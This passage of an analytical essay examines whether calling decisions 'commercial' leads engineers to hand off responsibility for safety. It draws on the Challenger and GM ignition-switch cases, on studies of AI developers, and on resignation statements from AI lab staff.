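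The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed. She began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that this was the problem. O-ring damage first appeared on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall studied it, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Schedules and budgets influenced what seemed normal, but in her account nobody deliberately weighed the lives of the seven crew members against a delay.

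Boisjoly's testimony supports her. The first chart he showed that night, taken unchanged from an earlier presentation, also contained the reasons for continuing to fly. Bench tests had shown that the rings kept contact with the metal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and he called this his "comfort basis" for flights within past experience. So the strongest opponent of the launch had himself accepted a good deal of deviation. He objected because the cold would take the seals outside the range everyone had got used to.

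But gradual acceptance does not explain why Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour. Earlier that evening, the company had recommended against launching, with the same history behind it. Vaughan's account explains why that recommendation so surprised Marshall, and why people who expected numbers gave so little weight to soot in photographs. The Commission's account better explains why Thiokol gave way.

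Vaughan's account also makes Mason's words less remarkable. Lund and Mason remembered the final review as a rational discussion of engineering facts. According to them, people disagreed about what the facts meant, someone had to make a judgment call, and judgment calls belonged to management. Mason had a new technical argument, that the rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. If the company normally settled arguments among engineers this way, "management decision" was a routine phrase, which may have done more to end discussion than a dramatic one because nobody thinks to challenge routine phrases.

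### The GM ignition switch

The GM case lasted more than a decade and had no single dramatic meeting. The company's specification required a torque of 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus five, to turn the ignition switch. In 2002 an engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved a switch that turned with much less. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine would then stall, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags would not inflate in a crash.

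Customers began to complain as soon as the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004, and GM opened an engineering inquiry that November. Anton Valukas, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, describes what followed in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). In February 2005 GM told dealers, but not the public, that the engine could stall, and asked them to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains. On 1 March, engineers showed a committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

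GM then closed the inquiry without fixing anything. At a hearing in April 2014, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), members read from company records that GM had done so because the tooling and parts cost too much and none of the solutions represented "an acceptable business case". The same phrase appears beside the inquiry in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014), a list of the exhibits. Diana DeGette, the committee's senior Democrat on the investigation, said the unacceptable cost increase was 57 cents.

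A second inquiry opened in May 2005 and produced a sensible plan to add an insert that would stop the keys from swinging, then redesign the key and eventually strengthen the switch. GM told dealers about the insert, but according to DeGette little more than 500 customers received one. The new key did not arrive until 2009, after a dispute with a supplier. DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 but did not tell the investigators or change the part number. For years the investigators could not understand why crashes in which the airbags failed were so much rarer in newer cars. The reason came out only in 2013, when an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and compared them.

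GM's count when it recalled the cars was 13 deaths. The compensation fund it set up later accepted claims for 124.

### How the class of a fault let cost in

GM's employees told Valukas that cost should not affect how they dealt with a safety problem. The safety consultancy Aerossurance, whose review *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's report at length, finds this policy odd because safety engineers normally set priorities by the size of the risk. But if employees followed it, they had to fix a safety defect whatever the price, while an inconvenience had to be worth the cost of fixing.

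The ignition switch case took the second route. At a June 2014 hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published as *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas said that GM's staff "were treating this as a customer convenience issue", so they looked at price and cost. In his written *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) for a Senate committee, he said they focused on cost because they had failed to see a safety defect. In other words, because the engineers had classed the fault as a matter of convenience, they did not weigh lives against the cost of 57 cents.

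Even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have come out differently if it had included deaths. At the time, US transport officials valued preventing a death at about $3 million. By that standard, spending 57 cents a car is worthwhile if it prevents one death for every 5.3 million cars. For the 2.6 million cars in the recall, the total would have been about $1.5 million, half the value of preventing one death. Tooling would have added a few hundred thousand dollars, which would not change the answer much. No one in 2005 could have known how many people would die, but suspecting that cars stalling at speed might kill somebody would have been enough to justify the expense.

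An "acceptable business case" is therefore not necessarily the wrong test for a safety problem. It went wrong at GM because the people applying it counted complaints and repairs. In the 3% case, an AI company that classified the failing safeguard as a "product quality" issue could likewise analyze customer satisfaction carefully, leave out hospitals, and conclude that the fix was not worth a week's delay.

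The company's incentives favored the cheaper classification. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that staff heard that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue, but also worked through years of severe cost-cutting. Aerossurance quotes another finding by Valukas, that staff who wanted a change affecting several models became responsible for its cost in all of them. An engineer who called the switch a safety defect would have committed the company to a repair at any price, and might have had to find the money for it.

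GM also discouraged some words that might have moved a fault into the safety class. Valukas told the House committee that people were sensitive about using the word "stall". In 2008 the company trained some employees to avoid certain words and phrases in writing. This is close to Bandura's euphemistic labelling, but the training cannot explain why the engineers closed the 2005 inquiry, because it came later.

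### Engineers who used the label themselves

Cost-cutting executives do not bear all the blame for this. Valukas found no evidence that any employee had made "an explicit trade-off between safety and cost", according to a passage of his report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014). The engineers themselves called the switch a convenience issue, and no executive is known to have told them in 2005 that it was a business matter.

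One reason was that the engineers who studied the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags. If that was the only reason, they were not handing off responsibility, because they didn't think anybody was in danger.

This can't be the full explanation, though, because they knew that the car could stall while moving and that the driver would then lose power steering and power brakes. In October 2005, a GM employee was driving an Impala home when she hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour and the engine cut out. She reported "a serious safety problem", predicted a big recall and said she did not like to imagine it happening to a customer with children in the back seat. She did not need to know about airbags to see the danger. GM recalled that model nearly nine years later, two days before the June hearing.

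The lack of an explicit trade-off between cost and safety is also weak evidence that cost had no influence. Once a company treats a fault as an inconvenience, nobody has to weigh the cost of fixing it against safety. The documents would look the same whether the engineers honestly misunderstood the switch or preferred not to look too closely.

Valukas found more signs of handing off responsibility in the committees. When his team tried to find out who had closed the 2005 inquiry, they found no notes, and everyone who had been at the meeting said somebody else was responsible. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his description of "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees". One witness called this the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outwards at others. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive,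 described a related "GM nod", in which everyone agrees to a plan and then leaves the room with no intention of carrying it out.

The account of the salute came from one witness, and Aerossurance notes that the report contains no proof that the behaviour was widespread. Valukas wrote that it was hard to tell whether a general culture was to blame. Some of the silence at GM came from fear instead. Steven Oakley, an employee, said he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

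Valukas recommended that GM require named individuals to sign off before an inquiry was closed without action, and that it never close a safety inquiry for lack of a business case. Barra accepted both recommendations. The business case rule would not have helped in 2005, because the engineers did not think the switch involved safety. The sign-off rule might have helped, since a person who has to sign a decision has some reason to ask what happens when a car stalls.

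### Did the report protect GM?

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejected the idea that GM's engineers had made an innocent mistake. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) called Valukas's report "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group accused him of leaving out material showing that managers at GM's highest levels regarded stalling as a safety defect.

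The group had a good argument. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that GM had fought and lost a 1976 case in which a federal judge treated loss of power on the road as a safety hazard. The group's director, Clarence Ditlow, told Time that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between 1966 and 2013. The engineers on the Cobalt committees may never have heard of the 1976 case, but the company's safety officials and lawyers should have. If they knew and did not correct the engineers, much of the blame for the convenience label shifts from the engineers to them.

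Members of Congress also doubted the report. DeGette complained that it did not fully explain why GM had not treated stalling as a safety issue, and that it held no senior leader responsible. Her colleague Janice Schakowsky produced documents suggesting that other people had received information about the new switch in 2006, and argued that the trouble went deeper than "one rogue engineer". A company in this position has an obvious interest in blaming incompetence in the middle ranks, which is embarrassing but less dangerous to it than concealment at the top.

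Valukas replied that he had looked for concealment. His team conducted about 350 interviews with more than 230 witnesses and searched 41 million documents, and found nobody who recognised a safety problem and hid it. But GM was paying him, he had about 70 days, and he could not interview anyone at Delphi, which made the switch. His conclusion also looks less secure because in 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, and admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect to its regulator from about spring 2012 until February 2014.

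That admission concerns the last two years, so it doesn't show that the engineers who closed the inquiry in 2005 were lying about what they understood. But GM was still slow after people in the company knew the fault was deadly, which suggests that "convenience" cannot explain the whole delay.

### The three links in the two cases

The argument about commercial labels begins with the claim that a label changes how engineers see a choice. The GM case supports this better than the Thiokol case does. Once the switch was labeled a convenience issue, committees discussed parts prices and nobody seems to have asked who might die. But the label came from the engineers and described the fault, rather than being a leader's claim to own the decision. At Thiokol a leader did make that claim, and three people's reactions are on record. Lund, a manager, changed his position, while Boisjoly and Thompson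 did not. This fits the idea that such labels work by switching people to a management role, although Lund also had more to lose by annoying NASA.

There is much less evidence for the second link, that engineers then feel or declare less responsibility. Boisjoly acknowledged management's right to decide but was miserable about the result, and Ebeling blamed himself for the rest of his life. People at GM did say that others there were responsible. However, most of what is known about this comes from interviews after the deaths, when they could have lost their jobs for admitting responsibility, so what they told Valukas in 2014 is poor evidence of what they had felt in 2005.

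Safety work stopped in both cases, which fits the third link. Thiokol's engineers raised no objection when the teleconference resumed, and GM closed its inquiry. But Thiokol's engineers had already tried and failed to persuade their managers, and GM's engineers did not understand the danger. These facts can explain why the work stopped even if no one felt less responsible.

Neither case therefore shows both a leader calling a decision commercial and engineers responding by handing off responsibility for safety. At Thiokol, a leader used the label, but the engineers continued to care about safety. At GM, people disclaimed responsibility, but no leader had told them the decision was commercial.

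### The limits of accident investigations

In hindsight, the warnings look clearer than they were. Marshall's managers had seen 24 successful flights. GM's engineers had a stream of complaints about a car that stalled, among a great many others. The US road safety regulator, whose job was to find such defects, considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) criticises the regulator for missing the defect. The regulator's failure doesn't excuse GM, which knew more about its own cars, but it makes stupidity or malice less likely to explain every missed clue.

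The witnesses had reasons to shift blame, and there was often no good record to check their testimony against. NASA did not record the teleconference. At the Commission's hearing of 14 February 1986, nine people from Thiokol, including Mason, Lund, Boisjoly and McDonald, took the oath together, so each could hear what the others said. Accounts also differed on the effect of Hardy's "appalled" remark. Mason thought it had probably affected junior engineers more than managers, whereas Lund, a vice president, said it had made him wonder what he had missed. At GM, several employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

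Investigators also study disasters and seldom look at the decisions that turned out well. Boisjoly said that managers at the many companies where he had worked sometimes heard an engineer's advice and then made their own decision. Presumably most of those products did not kill anyone. Suppose managers overrule their engineers on 100 releases and follow their advice on another 100, and two releases in each group end in disaster. Investigators would write two reports about managers who ignored engineers, even though overruling them had not changed the rate of disaster.

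GM's records would make a fairer sample, because the company kept a database of its engineering inquiries and the reasons for closing them. Independent engineers could judge which of all the faults from 2004 and 2005 were dangerous, without seeing the repair prices or anything that happened later. If GM had classed the dangerous faults correctly when they were cheap to fix but called them inconveniences when they were expensive, cost was influencing the label. If it misclassified the cheap ones just as often, ignorance would be the better explanation.

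## Interviews and surveys of AI developers

The engineers and managers at Thiokol and GM explained themselves after people had died. AI developers who talk to researchers usually do so anonymously, and many describe projects that haven't gone badly wrong. They have less need to shift blame than witnesses at an inquiry, but they still have reasons to present themselves well.

Developers' statements about responsibility fall into three groups: "it is not my job", "it is my job but I have no power", and "it is my job and I acted". Only the first can express a handoff, and sometimes it just describes how a company divides its work. Most of the researchers asked developers about ethics in general, including privacy, bias and surveillance, so their findings apply only loosely to a failing safeguard.

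### Who people say is responsible

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, nearly half of them developers, software architects or data scientists. But they put the question of who is mainly responsible for making sure ethical principles are followed only to managers, who could choose several answers. Of the 60 who answered, 39 named the development team and 39 named upper management, so at least 18 named both.

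Most of these managers, then, expect developers to keep some responsibility. An executive who calls a launch date commercial may intend to take on less responsibility than the engineers think.

In 2020 and 2021, researchers asked employees of a large multinational technology company who was responsible for AI. Some said everyone shared responsibility, some divided it between teams, and others assigned it to a single role, such as the engineer, the product owner or the chief executive. Most of those who said responsibility lay with the people who deploy a system were AI engineers.

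Some participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), including developers, said developers were responsible because only developers know how a system works. One developer, Manish, said that he and his peers couldn't "blindly close our eyes" and blame whatever they had fed into the system.

### "It is not my job"

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which is based on interviews with 14 people who design or oversee AI systems for combating human trafficking, includes some of the clearest handoffs of responsibility. One technology developer said that whoever applies a technology must question the ethics of using it, because its creator cannot know how it will be used. Another interviewee, who gathers intelligence from the dark web, said the results went through several layers of validation and that it was then "up to the courts to decide".

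Do-Ngoc and Carmel call this displaced responsibility. Both people had noticed an ethical concern and passed it to someone else. But a court can judge only the evidence it receives, and by then the developers have chosen which data to collect and what the system may infer. Similarly, a hospital can't take over responsibility for a safeguard if it has never seen the test report.

Vakkuri and colleagues reported in 2019 that developers passed responsibility to users and tended to see it in financial terms. David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 paper, attributed part of this shift in responsibility to modular work, in which engineers build systems from components other people wrote, then hand the result to others who adapt it further. Many of the 27 did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer. Baldwin and colleagues also cite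 Pant and others, who reviewed 38 papers and found that uncertainty about who is responsible leads developers to shift accountability to users or upper management.

Engineers also hand off responsibility for mundane reasons, whether or not leaders call a decision commercial. One employee of the multinational company said that many people who build AI don't want to stay responsible for a model once another team looks after it, because they might have to debug it when they would rather do something more interesting.

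Engineers often leave ethical questions to product managers, who set a team's priorities and help decide when a product is ready to ship. Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in related roles in several countries for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026). The managers were more likely to see their job as upholding standards set by senior people than as being gatekeepers with the power to stop an unethical product, which is how earlier researchers had described them. One manager said that a product passed through so many teams that he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

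Smith and colleagues ask where the chain of responsibility ends if engineers think product managers decide ethical questions and product managers think their own bosses do. It may not end, because the managers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey included chief executives, and most of the managers named the development team.

It is hard to tell how many product managers think like Peter. Smith and colleagues say only that "a portion" of them did, usually at larger and more specialised companies. In their survey, 17% of respondents ticked the closest option, a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to their role, as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly. Far more, 77%, said it was unclear what responsibility looks like. The figures are a little suspect, because 27% ticked "none", so at least 4% must have ticked both "none" and the option chosen by 77%. Fewer than half of the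 respondents described themselves as product managers, and people could qualify just by using generative AI in their everyday work.

Some developers don't seem to notice an ethical question. Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked someone who works on trafficking investigations whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, and the person answered, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". This looks more like ethical fading than a handoff, though it could also be a polite refusal to discuss the subject. In interviews with 40 developers, Griffin and her colleagues heard people describe balancing a measure of safety against a measure of fairness as if it were a technical choice. The developers only occasionally acknowledged that it was also an ethical one.

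### "It is my job but I have no power"

More often, developers say they can see the problem but can't do anything about it. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), they readily identified risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to introduce but felt unable to. Vlasceanu and her supervisor, Caroline Jay, call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". They attribute it to deadlines, commercial pressure, tick-box compliance and employers who reward speed over rigour. Vlasceanu says engineers who raise concerns also suffer for it professionally.

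The university's announcement doesn't specify how many engineers "many" refers to. But the finding agrees with an earlier study, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which describes individual cases in more detail. The study drew on survey responses from 115 software engineers who had had ethical concerns about their work, and on interviews with 21 of them.

One interviewee's boss wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning the tracking off whenever a worker left the site. His boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the solution as "too much work".

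Another interviewee had to write software that rounded off the coordinates of houses, which could wrongly deny their owners flood insurance. He proposed that the software answer "maybe" for houses close to a boundary, so that somebody would check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned, as did the other engineer.

Interviewees told Widder and colleagues that savings, or parents who could help with the rent, had made it easier to act on their concerns. One pointed out that engineers on US work visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the country if they don't find another quickly. Some people found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One said that working remotely had helped him, because he felt less connected to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

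Do-Ngoc and Carmel use the term "constrained action" for cases in which someone has decided what would be right but lacks the means to do it. One of their interviewees was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and believed that doing so responsibly required working closely with its users and the people it would affect. The fellowship that funded the project provided neither the resources nor the connections for this, and the developer later lost motivation.

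Losing motivation in this way can be a step towards handing off responsibility. The engineer who resigned over flood insurance said he had become cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could easily leave if asked to do something unethical. He still cared enough to plan his exit, but an engineer who keeps a distance from the work is less likely to notice the next problem, and a colleague might reasonably mistake the distance for indifference.

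Developers often exaggerate when they say they have no power. *Excuses, excuses* describes them as marginalised moral agents, but most of the 40 developers Griffin interviewed earlier had some influence. She asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only raise the matter with their managers, and seven said they had no such authority.

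When Griffin asked 35 of the developers what they ought to be able to do, 16 said they should be able to intervene directly, but 18 said they should only be able to escalate concerns. Those 18 accept a division of labour much like the one in the 3% case, where the executive decides when to launch. They have not handed off responsibility as long as they raise their concerns.

Developers may also be unsure what to do with the power they have. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Vaast calls their work morally ambivalent because there are reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. An engineer might think that launching with a 3% failure rate is wrong but that leaving customers with the old product is worse. If she then lets the launch go ahead, she doesn't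 fit any of the three groups.

### "It is my job and I acted"

Some developers changed what their organisations built. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a team making a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to take photographs to help distinguish workers with similar names, but the team decided that photographs could do the workers too much harm and left the feature out. Another interviewee's organisation designed a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no user accounts, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a button for leaving quickly.

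These projects were meant to protect vulnerable people, so the developers did not have to persuade anyone that doing so mattered. In the cases that Widder and colleagues collected, developers who got their concerns addressed often had a business reason to support them. When one engineer reported a problem in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated immediately because several serious crane accidents had been in the news. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to give up on identifying people from their faces, and the project switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He convinced them by arguing that the team didn't have enough staff for the original plan.

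The researcher did the reverse of what the executive does in the 3% case. He presented an ethical choice as a business decision, and the managers agreed. But managers who agreed because of a staff shortage could change their minds once they hired more people.

Refusing outright had mixed results. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Another developer turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He thought afterwards that it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. At least one survey respondent deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters.

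About 80% of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed said they had adopted at least one responsible practice, and taking a training course counted as one. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. This is the practice closest to testing the safeguard in the 3% case.

Leaders may make a difference here. People who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of adopting each of eight practices. The largest effect was for adversarial testing, where people at companies with a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of people at companies without one. Smith and colleagues write in their abstract that favourable conditions make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but this misreads a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial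 testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of people with one did, roughly nine times as many.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that policies cause testing. The same respondents reported both, and people who do adversarial testing are more likely to know whether their company has a policy. A company with a risky product also has good reason to adopt a policy and test the product, whatever its leaders say about ethics.

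### How often developers cite a business decision

In the interviews, developers often talk about money and deadlines, but few clearly say that a decision belonged to the business and was therefore not their responsibility. Smith, Baldwin, Widder and their co-authors did not count such statements. The closest figures come from interviews with 63 employees of the multinational company, some of whom worked in marketing, legal and human resources. Of the 63, 27 discussed responsibility, and three of those placed it with the business side, including its top executives. One of the three divided it, making engineers responsible for the system and the business responsible for the outcome.

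A manager in Baldwin and colleagues' survey came close to handing off responsibility on commercial grounds, writing that the company mainly built what clients required and "we cannot control the end usage". One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who worked on software for assessing supply chains, said that "we still need to drive revenue first". But this person also wanted to use some of the revenue for social purposes, so they had not stopped caring about the outcome. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping products. That explains why people might keep quiet, but it doesn't show that they feel less responsible.

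Developers mostly cite commercial reasons to explain why they lost an argument. In the location-tracking case, the boss accepted the engineer's concern but refused to pay for the solution, much as the executive in the 3% case accepts the failure rate and keeps the date. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. In the flood insurance case, the decision followed the client's wishes. That engineer resigned too, and neither man treated the business decision as a reason to stop worrying.

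These cases are evidence that a commercial reason does not automatically make engineers feel less responsible. They are much weaker evidence about how often it does, because the survey asked about ethical concerns that people had had with their work. An engineer who was told "that's too much work", accepted this and carried on would have had little reason to respond.

### Who takes part, and what they leave out

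The same problem affects most of the interviews. Suppose that 60 out of 100 developers have handed off responsibility and 40 have not. If 5% of the first group and 30% of the second volunteer for an interview about ethics, the researchers will interview three developers who have handed off responsibility and 12 who haven't. They will then report that 80% of developers feel responsible, when the true figure is 40%. The interviews support the conclusion that many developers notice problems and feel unable to fix them, but they can't show that these developers outnumber those who no longer see the problems as their responsibility.

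Baldwin and colleagues reduced this bias by telling participants that the survey was about AI practices, without mentioning ethics. They did not ask the developers who was responsible. They did ask how confident developers were in their ethical decisions, and 64% were at least moderately confident. These developers may make good decisions, or they may rarely notice the difficult ones.

Their survey also asked what respondents consider when writing the ethics statement for a research paper. One AI researcher replied, "Honestly I lie", and said that the section was an annoyance and that they always repeated the same two sentences about there being no risk. Some employees of the multinational company similarly complained that ethics checklists, though meant to make people answerable, let them tick a box and consider themselves clear of responsibility.

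Small samples are another weakness, especially when researchers recruit people they already know. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) stopped after seven interviews because they were no longer learning anything new. They recruited all seven people through their own industry contacts, and interviews within one network may stop producing new themes quickly. Griffin, who recruited developers around the world, kept hearing new themes until about the 35th interview.

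Developers also have a reason to say they knew a decision was wrong but had no power to change it, since this explanation lets them keep both a clear conscience and a job. Someone whose manager threatened to fire him can say this truthfully, but so can someone who never raised the problem and only assumed that nobody would listen. Smith, Do-Ngoc and their co-authors acknowledge that they relied on what people told them and did not watch them at work. To tell the two kinds of developer apart, researchers would need to see the messages, test reports and recorded objections from the time, and find out what the developers did at the next release.

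Few of the interviewees are known to work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Of the 21 people Widder and colleagues interviewed, only one worked for a big technology company, and he did not discuss any concerns about the company. Most were contractors, or worked for companies that sell to other businesses or aren't mainly in technology. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that researchers at AI labs have unusual influence because their skills take years to acquire and are in very high demand. If so, lack of power is a weaker excuse for them than for a contractor who is easy to replace.

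## Resignation letters and public statements from AI lab staff

Few of the people in those interviews worked at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Staff at these companies have explained themselves in public, mostly when they resigned. They chose their own words and usually gave their names, so readers can check whom they held responsible, why they thought the decision-makers acted as they did, and what they said about their own part.

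### Leaders who chose products or revenue

Jan Leike co-led an OpenAI team that looked for ways to keep AI systems under human control once they became much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

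Leike's main evidence was a shortage of computing power. According to TIME, OpenAI had dedicated 20% of its computing resources to the problem his team worked on, yet the team struggled to get what it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company was committed to doing more. That August, he promised at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". This promise covers many kinds of work that Leike's team did not do, so OpenAI could keep it without giving research like his any more computing power.

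Jan Leike blamed OpenAI's leaders for putting products ahead of safety, but he did not report that any of them called this a business decision. He also never accepted that the choice was theirs alone. He argued with them until he left, then helped lead similar research at Anthropic, a competitor.

Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February 2026 is closer to the 3% case, because the company openly had a business reason for its decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig, an economist, had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. She left as the tests began and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. But people had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations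 could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to keep those promises in the first version, but thought its need for revenue would give it reasons to break them later.

She divided the decision much as Harris and colleagues would. How to pay for ChatGPT is a question for management, but whether to exploit what people have confided is also an ethical one. She suggested other ways to raise the money, such as a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work their employees used to do. She evidently still thought she had a say, despite the business reason, although the harm she feared was manipulation rather than physical danger.

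### Statements that name no decision-maker

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in November 2024 and explained his fears on X in January 2025. He wrote that the labs were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", in which even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, and this pushes every lab to go faster. He blamed no particular leader or decision. On his account, the labs can reach a result that everyone regrets without anyone having chosen it.

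The resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, is harder to interpret. He wrote in February 2026 that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or what anyone had set aside. They may have been commercial, but the letter fits many other explanations too. He said he had seen how hard it is to live by one's values, both in himself and in the company. He also warned that the world was in peril from AI and many other crises, but Gizmodo found that a footnote meant to explain them only added the terms "poly-crisis" and "meta-crisis".

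### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than any of these. He was 27 and had spent about three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data before developers refine it. On X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and a self-improving one could do the research needed to build its successors.

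Coxon posted this at 5:04 p.m. in California on Tuesday, 8 September (already Wednesday in London), according to the timestamp in the post's ID number on X. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also gives Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, gives Monday.

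Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's attempt to explain why people go on building something they believe could kill everyone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

His description of OpenAI sounds more like ethical fading than a handoff, since people who have not grasped a danger have no reason to pass responsibility for it to anyone. But in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he also said that more people at OpenAI were there just for the money, and those people may fully understand the danger. He added that frequent leaks at OpenAI made it hard to talk candidly or to know what executives really thought. Some of his colleagues there may have been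 as worried as people at Anthropic but more careful about whom they told.

The people he described at Anthropic see the danger and treat it as their own responsibility. They think they have to build the technology themselves because it is dangerous. Haslam and Reicher would expect this argument to work best on people who joined a company for the sake of safety, as Coxon did. Queally (2026), drawing on an interview in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. Outsiders have noticed the same strength of belief. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, says his friends outside the two companies commonly find that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy".

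Coxon came closest to describing a handoff when TIME asked about the colleagues who stayed. He had talked to many of them before leaving, and they broadly agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening, concentrate on their own work and try to make it as safe as possible. They still feel responsible for that work but have given up on influencing the race. In the 3% case, an engineer like this would carefully repair the safeguard but never ask whether the company should be building a model so good at breaking into networks.

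This is mostly resignation in Knoll and colleagues' sense. It would become a handoff only if the engineer also thought somebody else was responsible for the race. Coxon ended his thread by asking whether his colleagues should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, so he seems to have thought they could still change their minds.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure would eventually make it "skip steps in the oversight process". He did not describe an executive overruling engineers about a release. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This seems to conflict with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly,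 but he probably meant that joining the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it. He told the Wall Street Journal that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

Coxon said less about his own part. When TIME asked whether he regretted his work, he answered "Definitely", then added that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that everything might go wrong. He did not blame his managers. His job was to make models more capable, so he could have called the danger a matter for the safety teams, but he didn't. He may still have seen it that way in 2024, as people who have just changed their minds don't always describe their earlier views accurately.

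Coxon also gave up money by leaving. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he told Axios that he had left after four. He said this meant he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His shares could have been worth a lot, because Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. TechSpot says he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed for less than four months, but on either account he left with no Anthropic shares.

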